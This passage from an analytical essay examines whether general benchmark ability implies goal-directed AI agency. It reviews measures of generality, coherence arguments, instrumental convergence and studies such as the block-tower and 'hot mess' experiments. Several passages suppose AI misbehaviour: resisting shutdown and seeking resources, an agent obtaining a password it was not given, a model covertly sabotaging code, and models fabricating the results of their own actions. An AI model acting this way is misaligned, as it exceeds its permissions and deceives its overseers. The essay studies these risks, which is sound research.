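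Individuals may not even share the same factor structure. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which the psychologist Peter Molenaar and co-workers gave each simulated person a different pattern of change over time. One person's scores followed a single factor, another's followed two, and so on. When the researchers compared everyone at a single moment, a model with one or two factors fitted extremely well, even when most individuals had some other structure. The study of 101 young adults mentioned earlier found a similar mismatch in real people.

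It is easier to test a single language model than a single person, because a language model normally starts each conversation afresh and a researcher can ask it the same question a thousand times. A psychologist who wants to know one person's chance of answering a question correctly would have to ask it many times and erase the person's memory after each attempt. Borsboom and colleagues therefore consider it impossible to test whether a statistical model of a population holds for each person in it.

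Developers can change a single model by training it further or letting it reason for longer. If this raised the model's scores in the same pattern that distinguishes strong models from weak ones, the general factor would describe changes within a model as well as differences between models. That would be the strongest support that scores could give the third premise.

Scores that rise together would not be enough to show a unified goal-directed agent, because a company with five unrelated programs would raise all their scores if it doubled its budget.

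### Measuring the generality of one system

A general factor is a property of a population of models, so it can't measure how general any one model is. In 2021 a group of AI researchers and psychologists proposed a measure that can. It requires a set of tasks ordered by difficulty, and it scores each system separately on capability and generality. Capability, in this narrower sense, is how difficult a task the system can solve, and generality is how reliably it solves tasks up to that level.

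Let *ψ*(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that the system solves. Capability is the area under this curve:

*Ψ* = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*.

The next quantity is the average difficulty of the tasks that the system solves, counting each level of difficulty equally:

*H* = (1/*Ψ*) ∫ *hψ*(*h*) d*h*.

A system that solves everything up to difficulty *Ψ* and nothing beyond it has an average of exactly *Ψ*/2. If it fails some easy tasks and makes up for them with harder ones, *H* is higher. The spread measures this excess, and generality is its reciprocal:

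*S* = √(*Ψ*(2*H* − *Ψ*)), generality = 1/*S*.

For example, suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 4 and there are ten tasks in each of four bands. Four systems solve these shares of them:

| System | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | *H* | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 | Unlimited |
| Slightly uneven | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
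| Unaffected by difficulty | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Hard tasks only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 3 | 2.83 | 0.35 |

Each system solves 20 of the 40 tasks and has a capability of 2, so an ordinary benchmark score would not distinguish them. The slightly uneven system solves ten tasks averaging 0.5 in difficulty, five averaging 1.5 and five averaging 2.5. Its *H* is 25/20 = 1.25, and its spread is √(2 × (2.5 − 2)) = 1. On a version of generality rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the consistent system scores 1, the system unaffected by difficulty scores 0, and the one that solves only hard tasks scores −1.

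All of these calculations involve only one system. Each of the hundred identical copies would have the same generality as the original, although their scores have no general factor.

The researchers applied the measure to 496 people who each attempted 23 mazes. No factor accounted for more than 12.3% of the variance, but some individuals were very general, reliably solving the easier mazes and failing only the harder ones. The general factor was weak partly because each test was a single maze, like the single benchmark tasks described earlier. Still, the data show that individuals can be general in a population with hardly any general factor.

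They also compared 48 people with 12 simple programs at continuing or completing series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but failed easy ones that followed a different rule.

The measure depends heavily on how one ranks difficulty. When the researchers analysed 419 programs that classify iris flowers by species, a type of decision tree came out as the most general under one ranking of the flowers, but a different type did under another. Choosing a ranking is harder with language models, for which a long multiplication may be easy and a simple puzzle about a picture hard. Ranking tasks by how many models fail them would avoid this problem, but the result would again depend on which models were in the sample.

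High generality also doesn't show that a system has a single underlying ability. A system could be a bundle of separate programs, each solving every problem in its own field up to difficulty 2 and none harder. It would have unlimited generality but no shared reasoning ability, let alone shared goals.

### Uneven profiles

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues defined artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They scored models in ten equally weighted domains taken from research on human abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% overall, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. They called the models' profiles "jagged". GPT-5 scored 0% for storing new long-term memories, 30% for speed, 40% each for memory retrieval and vision, and 60% for hearing. To reach 57% overall, it must have averaged about 80% in the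 other five domains: knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, and working memory.

An ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that it shouldn't, because a system's weakest part can limit everything it does. The proposed alternative uses a family of averages,

(average of *s*ᵖ)^(1/*p*),

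where *s* stands for the domain scores. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of *p* penalise weak domains more. At *p* = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. Averaging the results for *p* between −1 and 1 reduces GPT-5's score from 58% (Fourati's figure for the ordinary average) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

The scores are uneven, but the 24% is less informative than it looks because how far the unevenness lowers the total depends on an arbitrary choice. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. A number a thousand times larger would still be tiny, but it would double GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to 32%, because the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2.

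More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use AI agents. OpenAI estimated that between 1 August and 18 October, agents working without human help succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed also criticised the agents' research judgement (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026).

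Even a perfectly general system, in the 2021 sense, solves easy tasks and fails hard ones, so these success rates don't by themselves show a lack of generality. Writing the code may just be harder. One rough measure of difficulty is how long a task would take a person. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success was 11 percentage points lower on tasks about twice as long, while the gap between the two types of work was 54 points. This suggests that the type of work matters apart from difficulty. But the two types may differ in length, researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and the figures pool eleven weeks of work by agents rather than describing one model.

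### Why a strong factor can hide them

A profile can be very uneven in every model without weakening the general factor at all. Imagine three generations of agents with these success rates:

| | Monitoring | Data analysis | Serving code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 59% | 40% | 5% |
| Middle | 69% | 50% | 15% |
| Newest | 79% | 60% | 25% |

Each agent's best and worst results are 54 points apart, yet all the correlations are exactly 1 and one factor accounts for all the variance. Standardising the scores removes whatever makes serving code harder than monitoring for every agent, along with any weakness that all models share. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 40% for memory retrieval and 30% for speed, so comparing them would show no difference on either.

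Models also have individual strengths and weaknesses, and a strong factor leaves more room for these than its percentage suggests. In the earlier example of five benchmarks that all correlate at 0.8, one common factor explains 80% of the variance on each. The remaining 20% corresponds to a standard deviation of √0.2 = 0.45, measured in standard deviations of the benchmark's scores. If these remainders are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of a model's five will differ on average by 2.33 times 0.45, or 1.04 standard deviations. Among 100 models, one with average general ability would typically rank about 30th on its best benchmark and 70th on its worst.

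A high score on the factor also shows only how a model compares with other models. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six did the work to the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

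## What goal-directed agency is and whether generality requires it

The fourth premise is that a general faculty brings goal-directed agency with it. Some arguments for this are conceptual: they are meant to show that any sufficiently general system must have goals, no matter who builds it or how they train it. If one of these arguments were sound, a high position on the general factor would be evidence of agency before anyone had watched the model act. But people use "goal-directed" in at least three senses, and whether a thermostat, a chess program or a language model that answers questions on every subject counts as goal-directed depends on which sense they mean.

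### Three senses of "goal-directed"

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has goals if an observer can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has them and will act sensibly to achieve them. He called this method of prediction the intentional stance. An observer could instead predict the behaviour from physics or from the system's design, but for a complicated system that may take far too long.

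We hardly need the intentional stance to predict a thermostat's behaviour. "It wants the room to be at 20°C" works, but so does "it turns the heating on below 20°C and off above". The second description is just as short, and it still works if someone holds an ice pack against the sensor in a hot room. Assuming a goal is much more useful with a chess program. No opponent could trace the millions of positions it examines, but anyone who assumes it is trying to win can predict that it will usually capture an undefended queen.

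An observer can predict much of what the language model does by assuming it is trying to answer the question. If someone asks about French verbs, it will write about French verbs. But this goal changes with every question, and assuming a lasting goal as well, such as getting people interested in chemistry, may not improve the predictions. The model would then be goal-directed only within each request, however many subjects it covered, and would not be a unified agent.

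The second sense comes from decision theory. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and an agent fits the function if it always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is. For the thermostat, the number could be highest at 20°C. For the chess program, it could be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. For the language model, it could be highest for whatever reply the model actually produces. That last function seems contrived, but a serious objection below is based on it.

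The third sense is the propensity described at the start, to use one's capabilities and resources towards a goal. The definition comes from Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, who turn it into a score:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's capabilities allow − random result).

In one test of goal-directedness, a model builds a tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure each block repeatedly, with some error each time. Choosing blocks at random gives an average tower of 15 cm. Suppose one model could reach 17 cm by measuring carefully, but takes too few measurements and reaches only 16. It scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. A less capable model that builds a 16 cm tower, the tallest it can manage, scores 1. It scores higher for a tower of the same height because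 it made full use of its ability.

A thermostat would also score 1, since it always uses the one ability it has. A chess program on its easy setting would score lower on the goal of winning, because it leaves much of its ability unused. A language model that can check its arithmetic but doesn't would score lower for the same reason.

General ability doesn't amount to agency in any of these three senses. In the first, a system is an agent if its goals predict its behavior, which can be true whether its skills are broad or narrow. The second requires only that a utility function fit the system's behavior, and one can be found for any behavior. The third comes closest to measuring motivation, but Everitt and colleagues designed it to separate goal-directedness from ability, so any link between the two has to be shown empirically.

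### How much depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They mainly criticise a formal measure by MacDermott and co-workers that is related to Dennett's idea. Under this measure, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by assuming it optimises that function. The standard example is a mouse in a maze that may or may not be trying to reach the cheese.

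If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so the measure gives a hungry mouse searching for cheese the same score as one wandering about. Even with cheese in the maze, the mouse's path may fit several goals equally well. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or any food, or it might want to keep the cheese from a rival. With a second mouse, the calculations soon become unmanageable, because each mouse may act on guesses about what the other will do. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes the fit between a system and the observer's way of modelling it.

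A similar ambiguity arises with real models. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model walk through small mazes drawn in text. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. This could mean either that the model had acquired a minor goal of collecting keys or that the key distracted it from its only goal.

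Looking inside a system might help to settle such cases, though Rajcic and Søgaard doubt it. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that networks contain no trace of their goals, because many different sets of weights can produce identical behavior, so raw weights are a poor place to look. Arghal and colleagues examined their model's internal activity and could recover a rough map of the maze, including the model's own position and the location of the goal. Such a map falls short of showing that the model desires to reach the goal, but it helps to show whether the model made a wrong turn because its map had the goal in the wrong place.

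Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the observer has to choose which goals to consider and how finely to describe them. But once those choices are fixed, some systems can still be more goal-directed than others, just as some coastlines are longer than others when measured with the same ruler. An observer can also test whether the mouse is after cheese or any food by putting bread in the maze. So a claim that a model has goals needs to specify which goals, and in what range of situations they should predict its behaviour, and a general factor in benchmark scores provides neither.

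### Money pumps and utility functions

The best-known argument that capable systems must become agents starts from circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers a flat by the river to one by the park, the park to the station, and the station to the river, and will pay £10 for each move to a preferred flat. After three moves they are back where they started and £30 poorer. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* begins with such preferences to explain why one might expect an advanced AI to reason with probabilities and utilities.

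The general argument has three steps. First, an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Second, a highly capable agent would avoid such strategies, so its choices will fit a utility function. Third, an agent that maximises a utility function pursues a goal, as a chess program pursues a win. Critics have attacked the first and third steps.

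*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that no theorem establishes the first step. Suppose someone can't rank a job in Rome against a job in Oslo, and still can't when the Oslo employer adds £100 to the salary. If having no preference means having equal utility, no utility function fits, because Rome would need the same utility as both Oslo offers, and the second is better than the first. This person could lose £100 by swapping the better Oslo offer for Rome and then Rome for the original Oslo offer. They can avoid such exploitation without ranking the two jobs if they never accept an option worse than one they have already given up.

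Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, disputes the third step. We can list what any system would do after every possible history of the world, then define a utility function that gives 1 whenever the system follows the list and 0 otherwise. The system maximises this function perfectly. A robot that only twitches therefore counts as a utility maximiser, as does an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with A. Nobody can exploit the twitching robot, because it wouldn't pay for anything. If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, then maximising one can't imply goal-directed behaviour.

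The trick works because the function ranks whole histories. If it ranked only final situations, it would rule out some behaviour, such as paying to go to Paris and then paying again to come home. People do this because they enjoy being in Paris, and an AI might also care about more than the final situation. Shah adds that an intelligent system could have an excellent model of how its actions would change the world and not use it to choose them. Shah agrees that nobody would want to build such a system, but this means the expectation that AI will have goals depends on what people want to build.

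The main reply, Grace's (2021) *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but argues that some behaviour is still more likely. Grace focuses on whether a system's choices are consistent with its actual internal preferences. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. An observer could suppose that the assistant just likes this sequence of purchases. But if it actually cares about good memberships and saving money, and weighs them differently in different comparisons, it has a reason to change.

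The pressure to change could come from the system itself, from developers who dislike waste, or from competition with more consistent systems. Grace expects the result to look more goal-directed, since a system that sometimes works for an outcome and sometimes against it achieves less than one that consistently does either. For example, a system that values red balls inconsistently will probably settle on a fixed value for them, and is very unlikely to end up with twitching as its goal.

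This is a good answer to the claim that coherence has no consequences. But it assumes a system that already has something like preferences, and Grace says that the arguments may not apply to one that has none. It is also unclear how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace points out that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not made humans consistent. Researchers have begun to measure whether more capable language models choose more consistently.

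*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but argues that a system's behaviour will seem goal-directed if "utility maximiser" is a good description of the system. The utility function for the twitching robot is a bad description because it is as long as a complete record of the robot's behaviour, and one has to know what the robot will do before writing it. "Trying to win at chess" is a short description that predicts moves in games nobody has played yet. This argument makes the idea of a utility maximiser useful again by returning to Dennett's test, so one has to observe the system before deciding whether it passes.

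### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is prominent in discussions of dangerous AI, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A brilliant system could devote itself to curing diseases or to making paperclips. The thesis is a reply to people who expect a sufficiently intelligent system to discover good values by itself. It leaves open whether an intelligent system will have a final goal at all, so it doesn't support inferring an agent from a high general factor. If anything, it is a reason not to infer a system's goals from its ability.

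Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to similar intermediate ones. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources, avoid being switched off and keep its goal from being changed, because each of these makes success more likely. As Shah notes, Omohundro assumes from the start that the system has goals, since he defines an artificial intelligence as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world".

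Both ideas therefore describe systems that already have goals, but they still matter for a model whose only goals come from its users. An agent that has to fix a program by tonight might find it useful to obtain a password nobody gave it, and the better it is at planning, the more such shortcuts it will find. Everitt and colleagues treat excessive goal-directedness as a precondition for this kind of harm, and note that many ethical rules limit how fully someone may pursue a goal, for example by forbidding fraud as a way to make money. The danger depends on how far the agent will go for a task that someone gave it, and doesn't require one stable set of goals behind all its tasks.

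### What competence at many goals requires

A second argument for the premise is that broad competence requires planning, and planning is most of what people mean by agency. The closest thing to a proof is a theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an agent that receives a goal as an instruction and acts in a simple world with a finite number of states. An agent counts as general if, for every goal of up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. They prove that an observer can use such an agent's choices to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They call this estimate a world model and conclude that the agent must have learned one.

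The proof works by estimating probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. A researcher gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: the door opens at most 20 times in 100 pulls, or it opens more than 20 times. The agent commits to one of these with its first move, and a competent agent will choose "more than 20". The researcher then repeats the offer with higher thresholds, and at about 30 the agent will switch to "at most". From the switching point, the researcher can infer that the door opens about 30% of the time without looking inside the agent.

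If the true probability is *P*, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For *P* = 0.3, goals of up to 101 steps and *δ* = 0.1, this gives a limit of 0.07. For a much less reliable agent, with *δ* = 0.5, the limit rises only to 0.09, so even an agent that often fails needs an accurate model to succeed at long tasks. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random world of 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the world's behaviour with a small average error.

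Language models choose their words partly at random and rarely see everything relevant to a task. The original theorem covers neither situation, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both and requires competence at a narrower set of goals. For agents that act at random, the guarantee holds only if *δ* is below one half, and the estimate is less precise.

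The theorem implies that an agent competent at many goals has knowledge of the world. The converse doesn't follow, since a program could predict the weather perfectly without having any goals. The theorem also can't show that general systems acquire goals of their own, because its agents receive their goals from outside. They must pursue whatever goal they receive, even if it contradicts the previous day's goal. An agent with a strong goal of its own might do worse, because it would neglect instructions that conflicted with that goal.

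Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, and that the agent need not use it to plan. They also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it has to meet on the next step without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities that its actions lead to particular outcomes. The theorem therefore supports a limited version of the premise. A system that succeeds at many long tasks must have learned a good deal about how actions lead to outcomes, which a unified agent would also need to learn.

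A model's ability to plan might not come from a single planner. One speaker in the dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism* thinks a model might learn to combine many humanlike habits of thought so effectively that it seems to reason from consequences within a familiar field. Outside that field, it might never think of an obvious step, such as getting control of more computer chips, if nothing similar appeared in its training. This resembles the bonds model, because the goal-directed behaviour would come from many habits combined, without a general planner. On familiar tasks, such a model would be indistinguishable from a model with a single planner.

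*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) presents a harder case for this view. It imagines sealing AI systems in a box and opening it much later to find as much new science and thought as human civilisation has created over centuries. The post argues that the box would either need ruthless agents from the start or create them along the way, because over such a long time only the systems that got results would shape what came next. This is plausible if nobody is in the box to choose the next problem. But a model could score very highly on benchmarks by proving one theorem or writing one program at a time for people who choose the problems.

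### General ability from bounded services

The engineer Eric Drexler developed this possibility, which he called comprehensive AI services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He starts from the tasks people want done, such as translating a document, designing a protein or testing software. Each has a limited scope, a budget and an end. One service can develop new services, so the collection as a whole can learn to do almost anything. It would be general in the sense that matters to its users, but no part of it would need a goal beyond its current task.

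Drexler imagined many systems with different jobs, whereas today one language model does most of these jobs. His argument still applies in part, because a model that starts each conversation afresh can function as a different service each time, with the same knowledge and skills but a different task.

The usual objection is that big projects are hard to divide into separate services. Someone who asks for a new drug doesn't want to commission hundreds of services, check each result and decide what to do next. A system that did all of this would be quicker and cheaper, and it would have to pursue the project's aim for months while dealing with setbacks. This is a strong objection to the prediction that bounded services will remain the normal form of AI. It is a much weaker defence of the fourth premise, because the system that coordinates the project can adopt the client's aim only until the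 drug is ready. The objection is also an economic one, since it depends on what clients will pay for.

### Why developers build agents

Shah distinguishes the claim that intelligence alone lets us infer goals from the claim that humans are particularly likely to build systems with goals, and disputes only the first. The second is easy to believe because customers will pay more for a system that fixes a bug than for one that explains how to fix it. Developers can produce such a system by giving a model long tasks and rewarding it for finishing them. This training discourages the model from repeating steps without making progress or giving up early, and that effect doesn't depend on any theorem about utility functions.

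Goal-directedness doesn't require a general factor. A program that plays only chess pursues its goal persistently, and so does a guided missile, which has even fewer abilities. Developers could also make a model much better at answering questions without training it on long tasks. But if the same companies pay for both kinds of improvement, models with higher general scores will tend to be more goal-directed too, just as the scores of the five unrelated programs in the earlier example rose together with the company's budget.

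A defender of the premise can reply that general ability and goal pursuit are harder to separate than this suggests, because practice at long tasks may improve planning and error-checking, which then help with ordinary questions. In that case, training in goal pursuit would raise general scores, but the premise requires general ability to produce goal pursuit. Researchers could test the direction by training one copy of a model only on short questions until its general scores rose, and another copy only on long tasks. If the first copy also became more persistent on long tasks, by more than its greater ability to do them would explain, that would be evidence for the premise.

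## Whether abler models pursue goals more fully and steadily

Another way to examine the fourth premise is to check whether abler existing models pursue an assigned goal more fully and keep to it for longer. This does not test for a unified agent, because the user supplies the goal. But a model that uses half its ability on a task, or loses track of the task after an hour, seems unlikely to be one.

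### Block towers and unused ability

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google DeepMind, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. They also tried reasoning models but left them out because the models often made up the results of their own actions. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the study is more useful as a test of the idea than as a guide to current systems.

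Everitt and colleagues score goal-directedness by comparing a model's actual result with the best result its abilities allow, measuring both relative to the result of acting at random. Nobody can observe how well a model would have done if it had tried harder, so the researchers estimated the best result by dividing each task into parts, testing the model on each part separately, and simulating 10,000 attempts that combined the results.

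The task is to build a tall tower from two blocks, which the model picks from a set of three to five. Each measurement of a block's height has a typical error of 10%, so a 7 cm block will seem taller than an 8 cm block about 17% of the time if the model measures each once, but only 3% of the time if it averages four measurements of each. To estimate the best result the model could achieve, the researchers asked it only to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it chose blocks using height estimates with errors of that size.

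In a second task, the model is given the heights and has to work out how to make two towers as nearly equal as possible. In a third task, it also has to build the towers move by move, while 20% of its moves go wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupt it. The last task combines measuring, planning and building.

Most models did not make full use of their abilities, usually because they measured too little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when finding the heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still did not make full use of its abilities.

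The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on all four tasks, but this order had little to do with how well they performed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the others when building was part of a larger task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes in the building task, but hardly any that they had the ability to avoid, so they scored high.

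If this pattern held generally, models would differ along two general dimensions, how much they can do and how much of their ability they use. Goal-directedness would be a stable trait, which a unified agent would need, but we could not infer it from a model's position on the general factor in benchmark scores. That would count against the fourth premise, that ability and goal-directedness go together.

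Eight models are too few to establish this. With that many, a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could miss a fairly strong link with ability. The two most goal-directed models were also the newest. The models may rank similarly across tasks partly because the tasks all involve blocks and share some parts. If the researchers underestimated a model's skill at one part, its goal-directedness score would rise in every task that includes that part. Such errors can also hide a link with ability, since overestimating what a model can do lowers its score.

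A low score is also ambiguous. The model may pursue all goals weakly, or it may have a competing goal from training, such as keeping its answers short. A model that strongly pursued brevity would seem to pursue the goal of measuring blocks only weakly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that controlling for ability in this way might at least help with odd cases, such as whether a stone wants cheese. The stone can't move, so its actual, random and best results are identical and the formula gives 0/0. This seems right, because the stone's behaviour is no evidence either way.

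### Goals inside a model

A model can also fail because it misunderstands its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues examined this possibility by having OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes. It chose the best move less often as the mazes became larger and had more walls, but rotating or mirroring a maze made no measurable difference. Irrelevant objects did affect its choices. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

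The researchers then compared the model's moves with the rough map of the maze they had recovered from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the recovered map. They conclude that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

Some of this agreement is probably luck, because two of the four possible moves in an open area often bring the model closer to the goal, so a wrong move can easily fit an inaccurate map. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than they fitted the recovered map (87% against 83%). It is also unclear whether the map guides the moves. The model's choices changed only when the researchers altered its internal activity in every layer at once.

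*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that an internal state can direct behaviour. The researchers gave a Qwen programming model short lists of steps, such as checking whether a list of words contains any palindromes. They found the next step represented in 122 of the model's attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, and could usually read it there before the model began writing the relevant code. When they copied these heads' output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out the same step in C++ up to 96% of the time, counting partial matches. The internal state therefore specified the step without fixing the code used to carry it out, as one would expect of a goal.

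Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task description, compares it with the code written so far, and works on whatever remains. As evidence for this, they could redirect the model mid-step by changing what the heads read from the description. The model did not seem to store the goal and carry it along. A transformer can't pass a state along indefinitely, because it has a fixed number of layers and passing information from one position in the text to a later one uses up a layer.

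If larger models work the same way, an assigned goal exists mainly in the text the model is reading, and a different text will produce a different goal. This fits Drexler's bounded services better than it fits an agent with lasting aims. It doesn't rule out goals that training has built into the network itself, which a model would not need to read. Each study's main results also come from a single model, so they help explain how a model pursues a goal but not whether abler models do it better.

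### The "hot mess" hypothesis

If a capable model had one stable goal that differed from its developers', its failures should form a pattern. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail in this consistent way or are a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, software bugs from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety.

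Their method separates two kinds of error. A clock that is always five minutes fast has bias, while a clock that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow has variance. The researchers usually had each model attempt each question at least 30 times and calculated

error = bias² + variance,

error-incoherence = variance / error.

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

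The programming results show most clearly what this ratio measures. Suppose a model's code passes a particular test in a share *p* of attempts. Each pass counts as 1 and each failure as 0, and the target is 1. The average squared error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)², and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The error-incoherence is therefore

*p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*,

which is just the success rate. A model that passes 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 90%, and one that hardly ever passes has a value close to 0. For a set of equally weighted tests, the ratio is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the model tried again.

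A model can therefore improve in every respect and become more "incoherent". Consider two models:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 80% |

Model B has a quarter of Model A's error and varies less between attempts. It scores as more incoherent only because its bias is so much smaller than A's that variance makes up most of its error.

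The most robust finding is that, in every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions for which models reasoned longer or took more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both halves. Giving models a larger reasoning budget lowered error-incoherence, except for Sonnet 4, but this effect was weaker.

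*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* proposes that, on many questions, a long argument can make more of the answers look plausible than a short one can, so longer attempts would produce more varied answers regardless of who or what was reasoning. This is a reasonable objection to the multiple-choice results, but it applies less obviously to programming, where attempts with more actions also gave less consistent results.

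The findings on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU. As size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions and rose slightly, though noisily, on the hardest. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, as it does from model A to model B. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface step by step. As network size increased, bias again fell much faster than variance.

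Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group of people ranked a range of animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent were ranked less coherent. The survey records opinions about coherence and adds little to the measurements.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance without affecting bias. If model B gave the average of four attempts, its variance would fall from 0.08 to 0.02 and its error-incoherence from 80% to 50%. With o4-mini, variance fell at the rate this arithmetic predicts. An agent acting in the world can rarely use this method, because it can't undo an action and try again.

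### Whether inconsistent errors rule out a goal

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But they measured bias against the correct answer, not against any goal the model might have. A model that secretly wants to sabotage a program might hide a different bug in it each time. Different tests would then fail on different attempts, so much of the model's error would count as variance even though its goal never changed. Another model might misremember a date and give the same wrong one every time, which would count as pure bias even though no goal caused the error.

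Sometimes the best way to pursue a goal is to vary one's behaviour. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest strategy against a skilled opponent is to choose at random. One commenter on the paper pointed out that perfect players of such games would seem highly incoherent by this measure.

That comment was part of a discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a critical post by RobertM. RobertM argues that the technical definition of incoherence has little to do with what people normally mean by the word. Under that definition, a model with almost no error would count as highly incoherent if most of that error were variance, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also objects that the smaller networks in the surface experiment were biased because they lacked ability, not because they tended to pursue something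 else.

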